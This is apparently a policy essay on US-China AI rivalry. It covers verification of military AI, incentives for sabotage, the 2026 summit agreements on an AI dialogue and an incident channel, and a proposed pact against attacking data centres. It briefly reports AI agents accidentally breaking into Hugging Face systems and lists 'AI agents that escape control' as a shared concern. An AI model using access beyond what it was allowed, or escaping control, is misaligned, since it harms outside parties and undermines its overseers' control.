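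In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is harder to inspect than nuclear plants. A visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's other forces, but AI has uses throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors could learn military and commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that the leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware or digital watermarks. They assume that no country will get far enough ahead to reshape the world order, so their proposal offers little help if one does.

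Chips held abroad would be easier to verify. The United States could put some of its compute in a country it doesn't control and use it over the internet. The host could then destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. American forces might try to recover the chips, but they would have to do so at the same moment as the attack. The greater weakness is that a country with superintelligence might grow so rich that it no longer cared about losing the chips.

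Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to adopt such drastic measures today, and they are not sure that it should. Milder steps can also backfire. If Washington announced special rules for secret weapons invented by AI, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

No measure that the United States could adopt soon would reliably bind it once it had a decisive lead. But China may not need certainty about American restraint, because it is already unsure whether such a lead is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether Washington would use it to destroy China. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that the United States will gain a decisive lead and a 60% chance that it would then abuse that lead. Their chance of an intolerable defeat is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. This matches the earlier example, where sabotage removed a third of the danger, for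 a gain of 10 against a loss of 4. If American restraint lowered the 60% to 20%, the chance of defeat would be 0.10. Removing a third of that would gain China only about 3, which is less than the loss of 4, so sabotage would no longer be worthwhile.

The reassurance might also need to last only a few years, if China expected to catch up by then. But Patell and Guest deal only with threats to a country's survival. The United States could keep its promise and still gain the subnuclear dominance described earlier. A Chinese leader who found that intolerable would still have a motive to attack.

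### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. According to *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (News, 2026), they agreed at these summits to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase commits neither country to anything specific about AI.

The two governments went further at the September summit, where they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Officials had already discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the summit, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements on the summit. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese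 government "in November 2026". The American name for the dialogue, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

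Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on AI chips just before the meeting.

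The leaders discussed AI in November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But there are no public reports of a separate session between officials, so whether the exchange promised for that month took place depends on whether the leaders' discussion counts as one.

The two governments have not mentioned attacks on data centres, chip factories or AI companies in any of their announcements. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists shared concerns including the hacking of infrastructure, biological weapons, AI agents that escape control and military uses of AI. The agreement on human control would not rule out an attack on a data centre if a human ordered it.

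The incident channel comes closest. If American AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, Washington could use the channel to explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. The channel would help less after real sabotage, because China would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty. The published statements also don't define "incident". An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, and who would answer on each side.

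Kyle Chan called an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to the same article. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Mazarr proposes a much smaller step, a promise not to attack each other's AI facilities, which would not require inspectors to examine any models. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement about their nuclear facilities in 1988, a few years after India had considered bombing Kahuta. They have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992, and the agreement has survived several rounds of fighting. Trump and Xi could discuss a similar agreement for data centres at their next meeting, expected in Miami in December.
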